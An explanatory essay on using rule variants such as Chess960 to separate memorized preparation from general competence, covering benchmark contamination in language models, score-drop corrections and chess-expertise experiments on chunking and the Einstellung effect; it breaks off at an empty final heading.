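# Rule variants as a test of memorization and general competence, in chess and in AI benchmarks

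## What can be memorized, and what a variant takes away

A rule variant changes a task's starting conditions or rules and keeps the rest the same. Researchers use variants to find out whether a good score comes from prepared answers or from a skill that carries over to unfamiliar cases. On the original task, the score of a chess player, a pupil or a computer program can look the same either way. A small change to the task may reveal the difference, because prepared answers no longer fit while the skill should still work. Chess has had a variant designed to defeat preparation since 1996. People who test AI systems similarly rewrite examination questions, because the old questions and their answers may have been in a language model's training text.

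### Fifteen known moves

On 26 November 2026, the world chess champion, Dommaraju Gukesh, played Black against his challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, in the third game of their title match in Geneva. Gukesh played his first 15 moves in about two minutes, according to Prokerala's *World Chess Championship* (2026). Sindarov spent ten minutes on his reply to Black's ninth move, according to Lichess' *Thematic WCC Game 3* (2026), and by move 40 he had about eight seconds left. Sindarov explained in The Pioneer's *Gukesh out-prepares Sindarov as third game ends in draw* (2026) that "until move 15 he [Gukesh] knew everything". Gukesh gave much of the credit to the team that had prepared the line.

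In Chess960, also called Fischer Random or Freestyle Chess, a random draw before the game sets the order of the pieces behind the pawns. Even elite players have to think hard over the first few moves, according to The Spectator's *good keymer*. When the German grandmaster Vincent Keymer played Magnus Carlsen at Weissenhaus in 2025, the draw had put the knights in the corners, the queen on g1 and the king on d1. By his third move Keymer could already consider moving a knight into Black's half of the board, and Black could have answered by castling, which is impossible in standard chess before move four.

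Gukesh could draw on opening theory, the published analysis of the first moves in standard chess, and Keymer could not. Reference works list more than 1,300 named openings and variations, and some of the analysis runs past move 30. Players add their own private analysis, made with databases and chess programs. In the mid-2000s, the computer scientists Levene and Bar-Ilan wrote in *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* that experts commonly play about the first 15 moves from memory.

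Nobody can memorize the whole game. The grandmaster Luke McShane repeats the standard estimate of its size, made by the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1949. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give 1,000^40, or 10^120, games. Opening theory covers only the early moves of the most common lines, but serious games nearly always start there. McShane (2024) reports in *It's a knockout* that finding a new move that will trouble one of the best grandmasters can take days or weeks, and that it gets harder every year.

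### Fischer's shuffle

The Dutch enthusiast Philip Julius van Zuylen van Nijevelt proposed shuffling the pieces in 1792 because he disliked repetitive openings, according to the International Chess Federation's *History of Chess960*. Bobby Fischer, world champion from 1972 to 1975, worked out the modern rules of Chess960 with the grandmaster Susan Polgar in Budapest in 1993 and presented them in Buenos Aires on 19 June 1996. He wanted players who "must think instead of remember", as Frederic Friedel recalled from their telephone conversations in an article for ChessBase (2026). Fischer may also have had a personal reason. Hartston (1996), in *Fischer makes an unprecedented move*, pointed out that Fischer returned for a match in 1992 after twenty years away, avoided every fashionable opening, and may have had the idea while preparing for it.

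Under FIDE's *Guidelines II. Chess960 Rules*, the pawns start on their usual squares. White's other pieces are placed at random on the first rank, except that the bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours and the king must stand somewhere between the rooks. Black's pieces mirror White's. The pieces move as in standard chess, and after castling the king and rook finish on the same squares as in standard chess, wherever they began.

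The number 960 follows from placing the pieces one kind at a time:

- One bishop takes any of the 4 light squares.
- The other bishop takes any of the 4 dark squares.
- The queen takes any of the 6 squares still free.
- Two identical knights share the 5 squares left after that, in 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 ways.
- Three squares remain, and the king must take the middle one, so there is 1 way.

That makes 4 × 4 × 6 × 10 × 1 = 960 starting positions, including the standard one. If Black's pieces were drawn separately under the same conditions, there would be 960 × 960 = 921,600.

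Fischer thought 960 starting arrangements were enough to stop players planning their openings. The number of arrangements matters more than the shuffling itself. Garry Kasparov, Friedel writes, once suggested choosing ten interesting arrangements and letting everyone prepare for them, with the audience picking one just before the round. A professional team can prepare for ten, so players would have gone back to planning their openings. A player who spent a single day on each of the 960 arrangements would need more than two and a half years.

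### Three sources of strength

This section divides "memory versus skill" into three categories. Preparation means specific moves or answers learned before the test and recalled during it. Pattern knowledge is familiarity with typical configurations, which helps in positions that are similar but not identical to known ones. General competence is the ability to find good answers without preparation or a closely matching pattern.

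In the position where Sindarov thought for ten minutes, White's queen on e4 attacks a black knight on f5, which Black has just protected by moving a pawn from g7 to g6. White has a pawn on e5, and Black has two pawns on the c-file and has not castled. A player who has prepared this position recalls the next move. A player who hasn't prepared it, but has years of experience with similar openings, sees that the pawn on g6 no longer guards the dark squares f6 and h6, and that Black would like to free his game by advancing the d-pawn. A player to whom none of this looks familiar has to rely on general competence and calculate, for example, what happens if White pushes a pawn to g4 to chase the knight away and Black attacks the queen with a pawn on d5.

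Gukesh's own account falls in the middle. He said he "knew some of the plans in this structure", which is different from knowing the moves. McShane similarly says that grandmasters in general do not know every move in every position, but they know the standard ideas within their openings, so most new moves do not trouble them.

School arithmetic has the same middle ground. *Maya buys 4 notebooks at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get?* A pupil may remember from last week's worksheet that the answer is 8. Another pupil has done two hundred shopping problems and knows the routine of multiplying and then subtracting from the note. If the problem changes to 7 pencils at 2 dollars each and a 50-dollar note, that pupil gets the answer, 36, just as fast. But if the shop gives a free fourth notebook to anyone who buys three, Maya pays for only three notebooks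 and gets 11 dollars back. The routine still produces 8, so the pupil has to notice that it no longer fits.

A pupil who has learned a routine has pattern knowledge, which falls between memorizing the answer and understanding the problem. Like preparation, it comes from past examples, but it also solves cases the pupil has never met. Whether to call it memorization depends on what one wants to predict. It counts as skill for predicting how the pupil will do on the next worksheet of shopping problems, but it may help very little with problems that include an unusual condition. Much of the argument over what variants reveal is about this difference.

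### Where machines keep what they know

A conventional chess engine chooses moves by search and evaluation. The search generates the legal moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. The evaluation scores the position at the end of each line by how good it is for White. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Suppose White has two moves, A and B. After A, Black's replies lead to scores of +0.3 and −1.0. After B, they lead to 0.0 and +0.1. Black would choose −1.0 after A and 0.0 after B, so the engine plays B, even though the highest score comes after A. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, could examine up to 200 million positions per second.

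Many engines also have an opening book, a stored table of positions with moves to play in them. The engine can look up its moves until the game leaves the book. It then has to rely on search and evaluation, and it can make mistakes at this transition. In 1995 a prototype of Deep Blue lost to the program Fritz 3 after a crucial mistake at that point, as Levene and Bar-Ilan recount. The book is a separate file, so a tester can easily switch it off. The search works from any legal position, but the evaluation may carry some pattern knowledge, because programmers usually tune or train it on positions from ordinary chess.

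A neural network that plays without search has no such division. It passes the position through layers of numerical weights, trained on a very large number of examples, and scores each possible move. The program then plays a high-scoring move without generating a tree of continuations. Any opening moves the network has memorized are stored in the same weights as its other abilities. A tester can't delete them the way one deletes an opening book, and has to change the position instead.

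Language models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A language model is a network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, largely from the web. Test questions are also on the web because researchers publish them with the answers so that others can repeat the test, papers quote sample items, and forum users post worked solutions. If one of these copies enters the training text, training on it makes that answer a little more probable after that question. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, and a filter that looks for identical wording will miss a paraphrase or a translation. A model does not always memorize a contaminated item. A single copy among trillions of words may have almost no effect, but if a question appears on hundreds of pages, the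 model may reproduce it word for word.

### Two yardsticks from chess

An Elo rating is a number that predicts results between players of the same pool. If a player has rating *a* and the opponent has rating *b*, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

For a 2800 player against a 2600 player, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points from 100 games. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding 300 points to everyone in the pool would leave every prediction the same. A rating therefore has no meaning outside its pool, and a player rated 2750 in standard chess and 2650 on a separate Chess960 list is not necessarily weaker at Chess960.

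The centipawn loss of a move is how much worse it is than the engine's best move. Engines express an advantage in pawns, and a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. If the best move would leave White ahead by 0.50 pawns and the move White plays leaves 0.10, the loss is 40 centipawns. For comparison, one engine's evaluations put White 22 centipawns ahead at the start of standard chess and 18 ahead on average at the start of Chess960, though the most lopsided Chess960 arrangement gives White 57.

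Preparation lowers a player's average centipawn loss without making the player better at finding moves. A player who loses 24 centipawns per move when thinking unaided would average only 15 in a 40-move game that opens with 15 prepared moves of zero loss (25 × 24 / 40 = 15).

### Four kinds of change

The drop is the score on the original task minus the score on the variant. What the drop can show depends on what the variant removes, which differs across four kinds of change.

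| Change | Preparation | Pattern knowledge | General competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New start, same rules | Removed | Weakened at first, useful again later | Left in place |
| Changed rule | Mostly removed | Partly removed, partly misleading | Left in place, with more to do |
| Changed surface, same problem | Weakened | Left in place | Left in place |
| Regenerated item | Removed | Left in place | Left in place |

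Chess960 is the standard example of a variant that changes the starting position. Familiar set-ups are of little use in the first moves, as McShane says, but they become more useful later. The website of FIDE's Fischer Random world championship describes games that soon look like normal chess once the pieces have come out. Players can therefore use pattern knowledge in much of a full game, but far less in the early moves. Chess960 is also an imperfect test because castling can be very hard to visualize from some starting positions, according to the same site.

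Changing a rule can also make old habits harmful. In checkless chess, which Friedel remembers from his club days, a player may not give check unless it is checkmate. Players normally keep the king hidden, but under this rule that habit hurts them, because the king can march forward and attack without being checked. Similarly, a schoolchild doing arithmetic in base nine must write 7 + 5 as 13, and the familiar answer of 12 is wrong. The player also has to understand the new rule and keep it in mind, which is a separate difficulty from losing the use of memorized knowledge.

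The mildest variants change only the surface of a problem. If Maya becomes Tomas, the notebooks become cinema tickets, and the 20-dollar note moves to the first sentence, the answer is still 8. A pupil who memorized the exact wording may now fail, but one who remembers "the 20-dollar one is 8" still passes. In chess, a tester can swap the colours and flip the board, which changes every square in the problem's description but not the problem itself.

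A regenerated item keeps the pattern of the old question and changes the content, as with the 7 pencils and the 50-dollar note. Remembering the old answer, 8, no longer helps, but the routine of multiplying and subtracting still works, so a pupil who knows nothing else loses no marks. That pupil would lose marks only on an item that departs from the routine, such as the one with the free fourth notebook.

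## What a drop in score can and cannot prove

Suppose a player scores 80 percent on a familiar task and 60 percent on a variant of it. It is tempting to conclude that preparation was worth 20 points. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The variant removes the player's preparation.
2. It demands the same skill as the original.
3. It is no harder than the original for someone who relies on that skill alone.
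4. The player understands what has changed.

If all four are true, lost preparation is the only explanation for the drop. If the variant is harder or confusing, or tests something else, the drop overstates how much preparation contributed to the original score. If some preparation still works on the variant, the drop understates it. Both errors can occur in the same experiment and partly cancel out, so even a moderate drop may be misleading.

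### Drops with other causes

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave language models ordinary tasks and the same tasks with a changed rule, such as addition in base nine. They treat a task as a function whose output depends on the input and on background conditions, such as the number base. For example, 44 + 45 is 89 in base ten and 100 in base nine. The method of adding and carrying is the same, so someone who can add in general should do about equally well in both bases, provided that both are equally hard. But this sum needs two carries in base nine and none in base ten, and its answer is a digit longer. Base eleven has an extra digit to learn. Wu and colleagues doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists.

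Difficulty can also depend on how the player memorized the original. One of their tasks is to name a particular note of a famous melody in an unusual key. Someone who remembers the tune as a series of steps along a scale can start from any key, while someone who remembers the notes themselves has to recall the note in the usual key and then shift it. The variant is harder for the second person only because of how they memorized the tune, so added difficulty and memorization are hard to separate here, even in principle.

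One way around this is to measure something that should not get harder. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, concede that unfamiliar positions may also be more difficult. They therefore put more weight on illegal moves than on weak moves, because the rules for how pieces move are the same in every position.

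A variant may also test a different skill. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) compared models on two sets of mathematics questions and estimated that a small model, Phi-2, scored 36 points too high on the more familiar set. They suspected that the difference in format, rather than memorization, was the reason. The familiar set let a model write out its working, while the other was multiple choice and required an immediate answer, which put a model trained to reason in steps at a disadvantage.

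Players can also lose points by misreading the new rule or ignoring it. Wu and colleagues therefore add a comprehension check, a separate, much easier question whose answer differs under the old and new rules. For base nine, they ask which whole number comes after a given one. The number after 18 is 19 in base ten but 20 in base nine, so a player who answers 19 is still counting in tens.

A comprehension check catches only the most basic misunderstandings. A player can pass it and still slip back into base ten halfway through a long sum. The check may also require some of the skill under test. In another task, the models use an invented programming language that is identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero. For the check, they must work out what a very short program prints, so a model that reads programs badly could fail even if it understands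 the rule. Time may matter too, as Wu and colleagues suspect that people do worse under unfamiliar rules when they have to hurry but can recover if they have time to reason and revise.

Finally, a memorized habit may lower the score on the variant. Suppose a pupil taking a test of 100 true-or-false questions knows 30 answers by heart and guesses the other 70, for an expected score of 30 + 35 = 65. The tester then rewrites those 30 statements so that each correct answer is reversed. The pupil answers them from habit, gets all 30 wrong and has an expected score of 35, a drop of 30 points. But a pupil who guessed every answer would expect 50 on either test, so memorization added only 15 points to the original score. The other 15 points of the drop come from answering the rewritten questions by habit instead of guessing. Wu and colleagues cite a similar finding about language models: when a task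 contradicts the training text, larger models tend to follow the text and fail. A drop of this kind is good evidence of memorization, but it is larger than the benefit memorization gave on the original test.

### Memorization without a drop

A score that stays the same does not prove that the player had memorized nothing, because the player may have met the variant before. Testers pick changes that they believe are rare, but they seldom know what a language model was trained on. Wu and colleagues asked models to draw familiar objects upside down, and they admit that the web probably contains such drawings. The drop might be larger on a task that was absent from the training data.

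A solver may also recognize the original question despite the changes. Suppose a model has memorized a logic puzzle made of nine statements about dogs, and its answer. The tester replaces "dogs" with "headphones" throughout. The model could work out the substitution and recall the answer without doing any of the logic. Rewording has the same weakness. When Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately trained models on reworded test questions, testing with a second rewording did not detect this, but testing with new questions of the same type detected it in nearly all the models. Even with new questions, a solver can still use a pattern it has learned, like the pupil who knows the routine for shopping problems.

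Even a variant that removes everything a player has memorized may cause almost no drop, if the player could have managed without it. Let *m* be the share of questions whose answers the player has memorized, and *c* the share that the player could solve unaided. If the two are unrelated, the player gets all the memorized questions right and a fraction *c* of the rest:

original score = m + (1 − m)c

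variant score = c

drop = m(1 − c)

If two players have each memorized 30 percent of the answers, one who can solve 40 percent of the questions unaided will drop 18 points (0.3 × 0.6), while one who can solve 90 percent will drop only 3 (0.3 × 0.1). The drop therefore measures how much a player depended on memorized answers, which can be far less than how much the player memorized.

Small drops are especially hard to interpret on tests where the best scores have bunched together, because a difference of a point or two could come from chance or from the wording of the instructions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports an analysis of 60 widely used AI benchmarks, 29 of which had this bunching to a high or very high degree.

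### Subtracting a reference player's drop

A tester can correct for added difficulty by giving both versions to a reference player who cannot have memorized the original. For a language model, the reference could be a model whose training ended before the test came out.

To see what the correction does, treat a score as a sum. Let *C* be the player's competence and *D* the difficulty of the task, both in points. Let *X* be the points gained from exposure, which covers preparation and any familiar patterns, and let *A* be the cost of adapting to changed rules. With a prime (′) for values on the variant, the player's scores are:

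original = C + X − D

variant = C + X′ − D′ − A

drop = (X − X′) + (D′ − D) + A

Only the first bracket is lost exposure. The reference player has no exposure to lose, so the reference's drop is (D′ − D) + A*ᵣ*, where A*ᵣ* is the reference's own cost of adapting. Subtracting it leaves:

corrected drop = (X − X′) + (A − A*ᵣ*)

If adapting to the variant lowers both players' scores by the same amount, the corrected drop equals the benefit of exposure that the player lost. Suppose the player falls from 80 to 60 percent and the reference from 70 to 58. The corrected drop is then 20 minus 12, or 8 points. Judging by the reference's drop, a player who scores 60 on the variant should score about 72 on the original without special exposure, but this player scored 80.

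Economists call this method difference-in-differences. To estimate the effect of raising the minimum wage, for example, they compare the change in states that raised it with the change in states that did not. They have to assume parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had raised the wage. The equivalent assumption here is that the player would have lost 12 points, as the reference did, without any exposure to the original.

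The corrected drop can be too high or too low. A reference player who has never seen the original has no old habits to suppress, so A may be larger than A*ᵣ*. If those habits lower the player's score by 3 extra points, only 5 of the 8 points come from losing the benefit of exposure. The reference player may also have had some exposure to the original. If 5 points of its 12-point drop came from lost memorization, the variant was only 7 points harder, and the player's corrected drop should be 13.

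Dekoninck and colleagues use many reference models instead of one. They run 20 models, plus one that guesses at random, on the original test and on a comparison test, which may contain reworded questions, new questions of the same type or a different test of the same subject. They then match the two sets of scores by rank. If the middle reference model gets 60 percent on the comparison test and the middle score on the original is 37 percent, then a model that gets 60 on the comparison test should get about 37 on the original. A smooth curve through these pairs gives the expected score for any other model. As a formula,

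effect = actual score on the original − H(score on the comparison test),

where *H* is the curve. They illustrate it with a model that gets 60 percent on the comparison test and 72 on the original. The simple drop is 12 points, but the expected score on the original is only 37, so the effect is 35 points. Here the original was the harder test, and the simple drop hid about two thirds of the effect.

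They also repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the models and questions to see whether chance could explain the result. Contaminated reference models raise the expected score, so the method misses some contamination but is also less likely to wrongly flag a clean model.

### The choice of scale

When we subtract one drop from another, we assume that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. If one player falls from 95 to 85 percent and another from 60 to 45, the first loses fewer points, 10 against 15. But the first player's errors have tripled, from 5 to 15 in a hundred, while the second player's have risen by less than half, from 40 to 55.

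Log-odds are a common alternative to points. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. On this scale the two falls are:

ln(95/5) − ln(85/15) = 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21

ln(60/40) − ln(45/55) = 0.41 − (−0.20) = 0.61

In log-odds, the first fall is twice as large as the second. If the first is the player's fall and the second is the reference's, the corrected drop is −5 points, which suggests no memorization, or +0.60 in log-odds, which suggests a good deal of it.

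The right scale depends on how the variant makes the task harder. If everyone gets the same number of extra questions wrong, the drop should be measured in percentage points. Log-odds are right if the variant makes each question harder by a fixed amount, as a stronger opponent makes a chess game harder. By the Elo formula, a fall from 95 to 85 percent corresponds to opponents who are 210 rating points stronger, and a fall from 60 to 45 percent to opponents who are 105 points stronger. Neither scale fits if, for example, a tenth of the questions are misprinted and nobody can answer them. Everyone then loses a tenth of their score, so 95 becomes 85.5 and 60 becomes 54.

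Econometricians have the same difficulty. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that if parallel trends hold for wages in dollars, they will generally not hold for the logarithm of wages. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when the assumption holds on every scale. For test scores, it does so in two main cases, or a mixture of them: chance decided who had memorized the original, or the variant was exactly as hard as the original for people who had not.

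Testers can arrange the first case by teaching the answers to a random half of a group. Otherwise, it helps to find a reference who does about as well as the player on the variant. If both score 60 on the variant, and the player scores 80 on the original while the reference scores 72, the player has the larger drop on any scale that ranks higher scores above lower ones. In the earlier example, the reference's 58 was close to the player's 60, and the correction is about 8 points whether one calculates it in points or in log-odds.

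### What ratings hide

Comparing Elo ratings in standard chess and Chess960 cannot show how much players in general depend on preparation. Elo measures players only relative to each other, so if losing preparation made every player 200 points weaker, their ratings would stay the same.

If some players depend on preparation more than others, a separate Chess960 rating list will show those differences but not the overall loss. In this invented example, both lists average 2700.

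| Player | Standard rating | Worth of preparation | Strength without it | Chess960 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2800 | 200 | 2600 | 2750 |
| B | 2700 | 200 | 2500 | 2650 |
| C | 2600 | 50 | 2550 | 2700 |

Player C's rating is 100 points higher on the Chess960 list, although C also plays worse without preparation, because C's play declines less than the others'. Similarly, the same people leading both lists would not show that preparation matters little, because their play may all have declined by about the same amount.

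Centipawn loss avoids this problem by comparing each move with an engine's choice, but a tester must then allow for the difficulty of the positions. Dekoninck and colleagues' method has the same limit as ratings, since it can only detect whether a model is more contaminated than the reference models. They argue that this is enough for choosing between models.

### Skill, experience and stored knowledge

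Whether exposure should count against a player is a separate question from how to measure it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is weak evidence of intelligence unless one knows how much knowledge and experience went into it. Developers can raise a program's skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. A program could, for example, store an enormous table of game situations with a good action for each, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar entry. With enough data, Chollet writes, such a program could master any video game, yet it could do almost nothing else. A strong human chess player is different, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it using abilities that also work on other tasks.

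Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the measure is a weighted average over many tasks. Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is high if the simplest solution that worked in training needs a lot of changes before it works in the test. Of two systems that reach the same skill on the same task, the one that needed half as much prior knowledge and experience gets twice the credit.

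Chollet suggests a different use of rule variants, in which a system is trained on one game and then given several related games that its developers have never seen. The score would be how much experience the system needs to reach a set level in each. Measuring only the initial drop would miss this difference between players. Two players might both fall from 80 to 60 percent when they first meet a variant, but one might be back at 80 after ten games and the other after a thousand.

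The main objection is that stored knowledge is part of competence. Chollet traces this view to early AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky, who in 1968 defined AI by the tasks machines could perform, regardless of how they came to perform them. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, acquired knowledge and skills, and many intelligence tests measure both. On this view, knowing the first 15 moves of an opening is part of being good at chess, just as knowing particular languages is part of being a good translator.

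In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. He also quotes the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model describes. Gurevich's more technical objection is to the measure of generalization difficulty, a ratio of two program lengths. The length of the shortest program for a job depends on the programming language, but only up to an added constant. Theorists usually ignore this constant, but it can greatly change a ratio. For example, lengths of 1 and 100 give a difficulty of 1/100. In a language that adds a million to both, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task moves from one end of the scale to the other. Gurevich does not think the general approach depends on this formula.

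Chollet says that other definitions may be valid, and that performance on a task is the right measure when the task is the goal. A captain choosing a team for a standard chess tournament should use the 80 percent score, which includes the effect of preparation. The 60 percent score is the better guide for a Chess960 tournament.

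## Laboratory experiments on chess experts outside familiar positions

Psychologists who study chess can change a position while keeping the task, time limit and instructions the same, and can express the effect as a difference in playing strength. The Elo scale they use has an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200 points. Candidate masters are rated 2000 to 2200, masters 2200 to 2400, international masters 2400 to 2500, and grandmasters above 2500.

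### Memory for real and random positions

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, an intermediate player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master did best on positions from real games but lost this advantage when Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random. A later review, *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996), reports that on the random positions the master placed about 2 pieces correctly, the intermediate player 2.5 and the beginner 3. Psychology textbooks turned this result into a general rule that experts lose their superior memory when the material is random.

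Chase and Simon's explanation was that strong players remember groups of pieces, which they called chunks. For example, White's king on g1, rook on f1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2 stand together in so many games that a master can store all five as one item. If a person can hold four items in mind, a master with four such groups remembers 20 pieces and a beginner remembers four. Random placement breaks up most of the groups, so the master also has to remember single pieces. Chunks are a form of pattern knowledge, and some are linked to information about which moves tend to be good, so they help in play as well as in memory tests.

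The original experiment tested only three people, too few to reveal a small difference. Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments with random boards, including the original one, and the strongest group remembered more than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 600 times. Players rated 400 points higher remembered about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a position from a game. If the weaker player's drop in recall between game positions and random boards is taken as the measure of how much harder random boards are, familiar arrangements account for about four of those five pieces. Gobet and Simon also considered whether masters guess more often, but this is unlikely because in their own experiments masters put slightly fewer pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did.

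The small advantage also appears outside chess. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) covers 55 experiments on random material from games, music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts did better than novices in 49 of them. In the studies with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41. It fell to 0.29 after a correction for small studies, which tend to go unpublished when they find little. At 0.29, expertise accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in recall.

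Gobet and Simon think that masters remember random boards better than weaker players mainly because a few familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, appear on them by chance. A computer simulation supports this explanation, since the program remembered more of the random boards as it learned more chunks from real games. They also suggest that masters know the board itself better, for example which squares are a knight's move apart.

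Smith, Bartlett and colleagues (2021) found evidence for this second explanation in *Are the Advantages of Chess Expertise on Visuo-Spatial Working Memory Capacity*. They showed 14 experts and 15 novices one to eight randomly placed chess pieces or invented shapes for 0.3 seconds, then asked whether a second arrangement was different. The experts did better with both, though they could have had no chunks for the invented shapes. Their advantage disappeared when the pieces and shapes were no longer on an eight-by-eight board. Experts' advantage on random boards therefore comes partly from familiarity with the board itself, which most chess variants, including Chess960, leave unchanged.

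Chunks alone cannot explain how masters recall several briefly shown positions in a row, because this would require more chunks than short-term memory can hold. Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that frequently used chunks grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. A template for an opening might fix the pawns and leave a slot for White's bishop, which could stand on d3 or e2. Lane and Chang, in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, argue that conceptual knowledge also helps stronger players remember positions. Such knowledge could explain part of their advantage on real positions, but it is hard to see how it would help on random ones, which have no plans or themes to understand.

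### Specialists outside their own openings

In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet tested how well chess experts remembered positions and found good moves outside the openings they specialized in, a milder change than randomizing the board. Because players with the same rating often specialize in different openings, the researchers could compare specialists in two openings, ranging from candidate masters to grandmasters. The players recalled positions and solved problems from both openings, and also worked on neutral positions that were hard to trace to any particular opening.

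This design deals with the problem that one set of positions may be harder than the other. Call the openings P and Q. Suppose that specializing in an opening adds *s* points to a player's score on its positions, and that the Q positions are harder by *h* points. Then, for players of equal general strength:

P specialists' score on P − their score on Q = s + h

Q specialists' score on Q − their score on P = s − h

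The average of the two differences is *s*, so the difficulty cancels out. Each group acts as the reference for the other.

*No level up!* (Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) reports that, with one exception, the players did best on positions from their own opening. The advantage was about one standard deviation of skill in both recall and problem solving. A grandmaster rated 2500 would thus perform outside their specialty like a master rated 2300 who specialized in that opening.

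In their own opening, the players also considered fewer moves and followed them further ahead than they did in the other opening. A natural explanation is that specialists already know which moves are worth considering, but in an unfamiliar position they first have to spend time finding out, even if they can calculate just as well.

The one-standard-deviation difference reflects both preparation and pattern knowledge, because specialists know the moves and the typical plans of their opening. It leaves out some of their stored knowledge, because positions from the other opening are still ordinary chess and an experienced player has seen many like them. The estimate may be somewhat too high as a measure of what study adds, because players choose their own specialties. Someone who is naturally good at sharp attacking positions may take up an opening that leads to them, and would have done better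 on those positions even without studying it.

### Familiar solutions that block better ones

Stored knowledge can also make a player worse. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people a series of water-jug measuring puzzles that all had the same long solution. When he then gave them a puzzle that needed a shorter method, 64 percent failed, compared with 5 percent of a group that had not practised the long solution.

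In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) looked for the same effect in 34 strong players. They showed each player a position in which White could force checkmate in five moves by a smothered mate, a famous pattern in which White gives up the queen to block the king's escape and then mates with a knight. White could also force a less familiar mate in three. The players were told to find the shortest win and had unlimited time.

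All six grandmasters found the shorter mate, but only three of the six international masters, two of the 11 masters and none of the 11 candidate masters did. Bilalić and colleagues then moved one black bishop from c6 to h5, which rules out the smothered mate but still allows the mate in three. Everyone who had missed the shorter mate now found it. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 36 other strong players simply to find the best move in several positions. In both experiments, they showed weaker players the versions without the familiar solution to gauge how hard the better solution was to find.

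| Experts, familiar solution available | First experiment | Second experiment | Weaker players, familiar solution removed | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International masters (with grandmasters in the second experiment) | 50% | 92% | Class A (1800–2000) | 63% | 91% |
| Masters | 18% | 69% | Class B (1600–1800) | 13% | 66% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 35% | Class C (1400–1600) | 0% | 47% |

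In each row the two groups did about equally well, although the experts were about three standard deviations stronger. By the Elo formula, a player with a 600-point advantage should score about 97 points from 100 games. The groups were small. The two zeros in the first experiment are also weak evidence of the size of the effect, since an even weaker group would also have scored zero. The similar pattern in the second experiment is better evidence.

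The smothered mate interfered with the players' search for the three-move mate. They did much better when that familiar solution was removed, so they already had the knowledge they needed. A lack of preparation cannot explain their failures, because removing a familiar solution should not help someone who is unprepared. The pupil who answers reversed true-or-false questions from habit shows the same kind of interference.

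The recorded times suggest one way this happened. Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed gave up after about eight or nine seconds. When the smothered mate was no longer possible, candidate masters needed two minutes on average to find the three-move mate, so having a good solution may have led them to stop looking too soon. But the players who succeeded in the original position had not looked for longer. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a second cause by tracking eye movements. Players who chose a familiar but inferior move kept looking at it throughout, while experts who found the best move gradually turned away from it. All the experts avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder, so familiar moves are most likely to mislead experts when they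 still work fairly well.

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that greater expertise makes players more flexible. The trend across their groups supports this, but the success of all six grandmasters does not prove that grandmasters are immune. In their statistical model, a grandmaster rated 2550 has a 64 percent chance of finding the shorter mate, and six such players would all succeed about 7 percent of the time.

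Their third, harder experiment gave 12 specialists in one opening line three similar positions from it. In the first position, Black should advance a pawn to g5. In the second, White's bishop stands on e2 instead of d3, and the advance is a mistake. The specialists knew both positions and solved them. In the third position, the bishop is still on e2, but a white knight has moved to b3, which makes the advance correct again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the other seven players did. Most players considered the advance but rejected it. They had learned when the standard plan fails, and they applied that lesson to a position where it no longer held.

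Changed rules may produce more interference of this kind. In 1989 Frensch and Sternberg had bridge experts and novices play modified versions of the game against a computer. The experts still played better, but deep changes to the game's structure hurt their play more than the novices'. Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a new game, so bridge experts are not experts in it. This is a fair objection to calling experts inflexible, but old habits would still inflate the experts' drop in performance, even when it is corrected for the novices' drop.

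### How many opening moves players know

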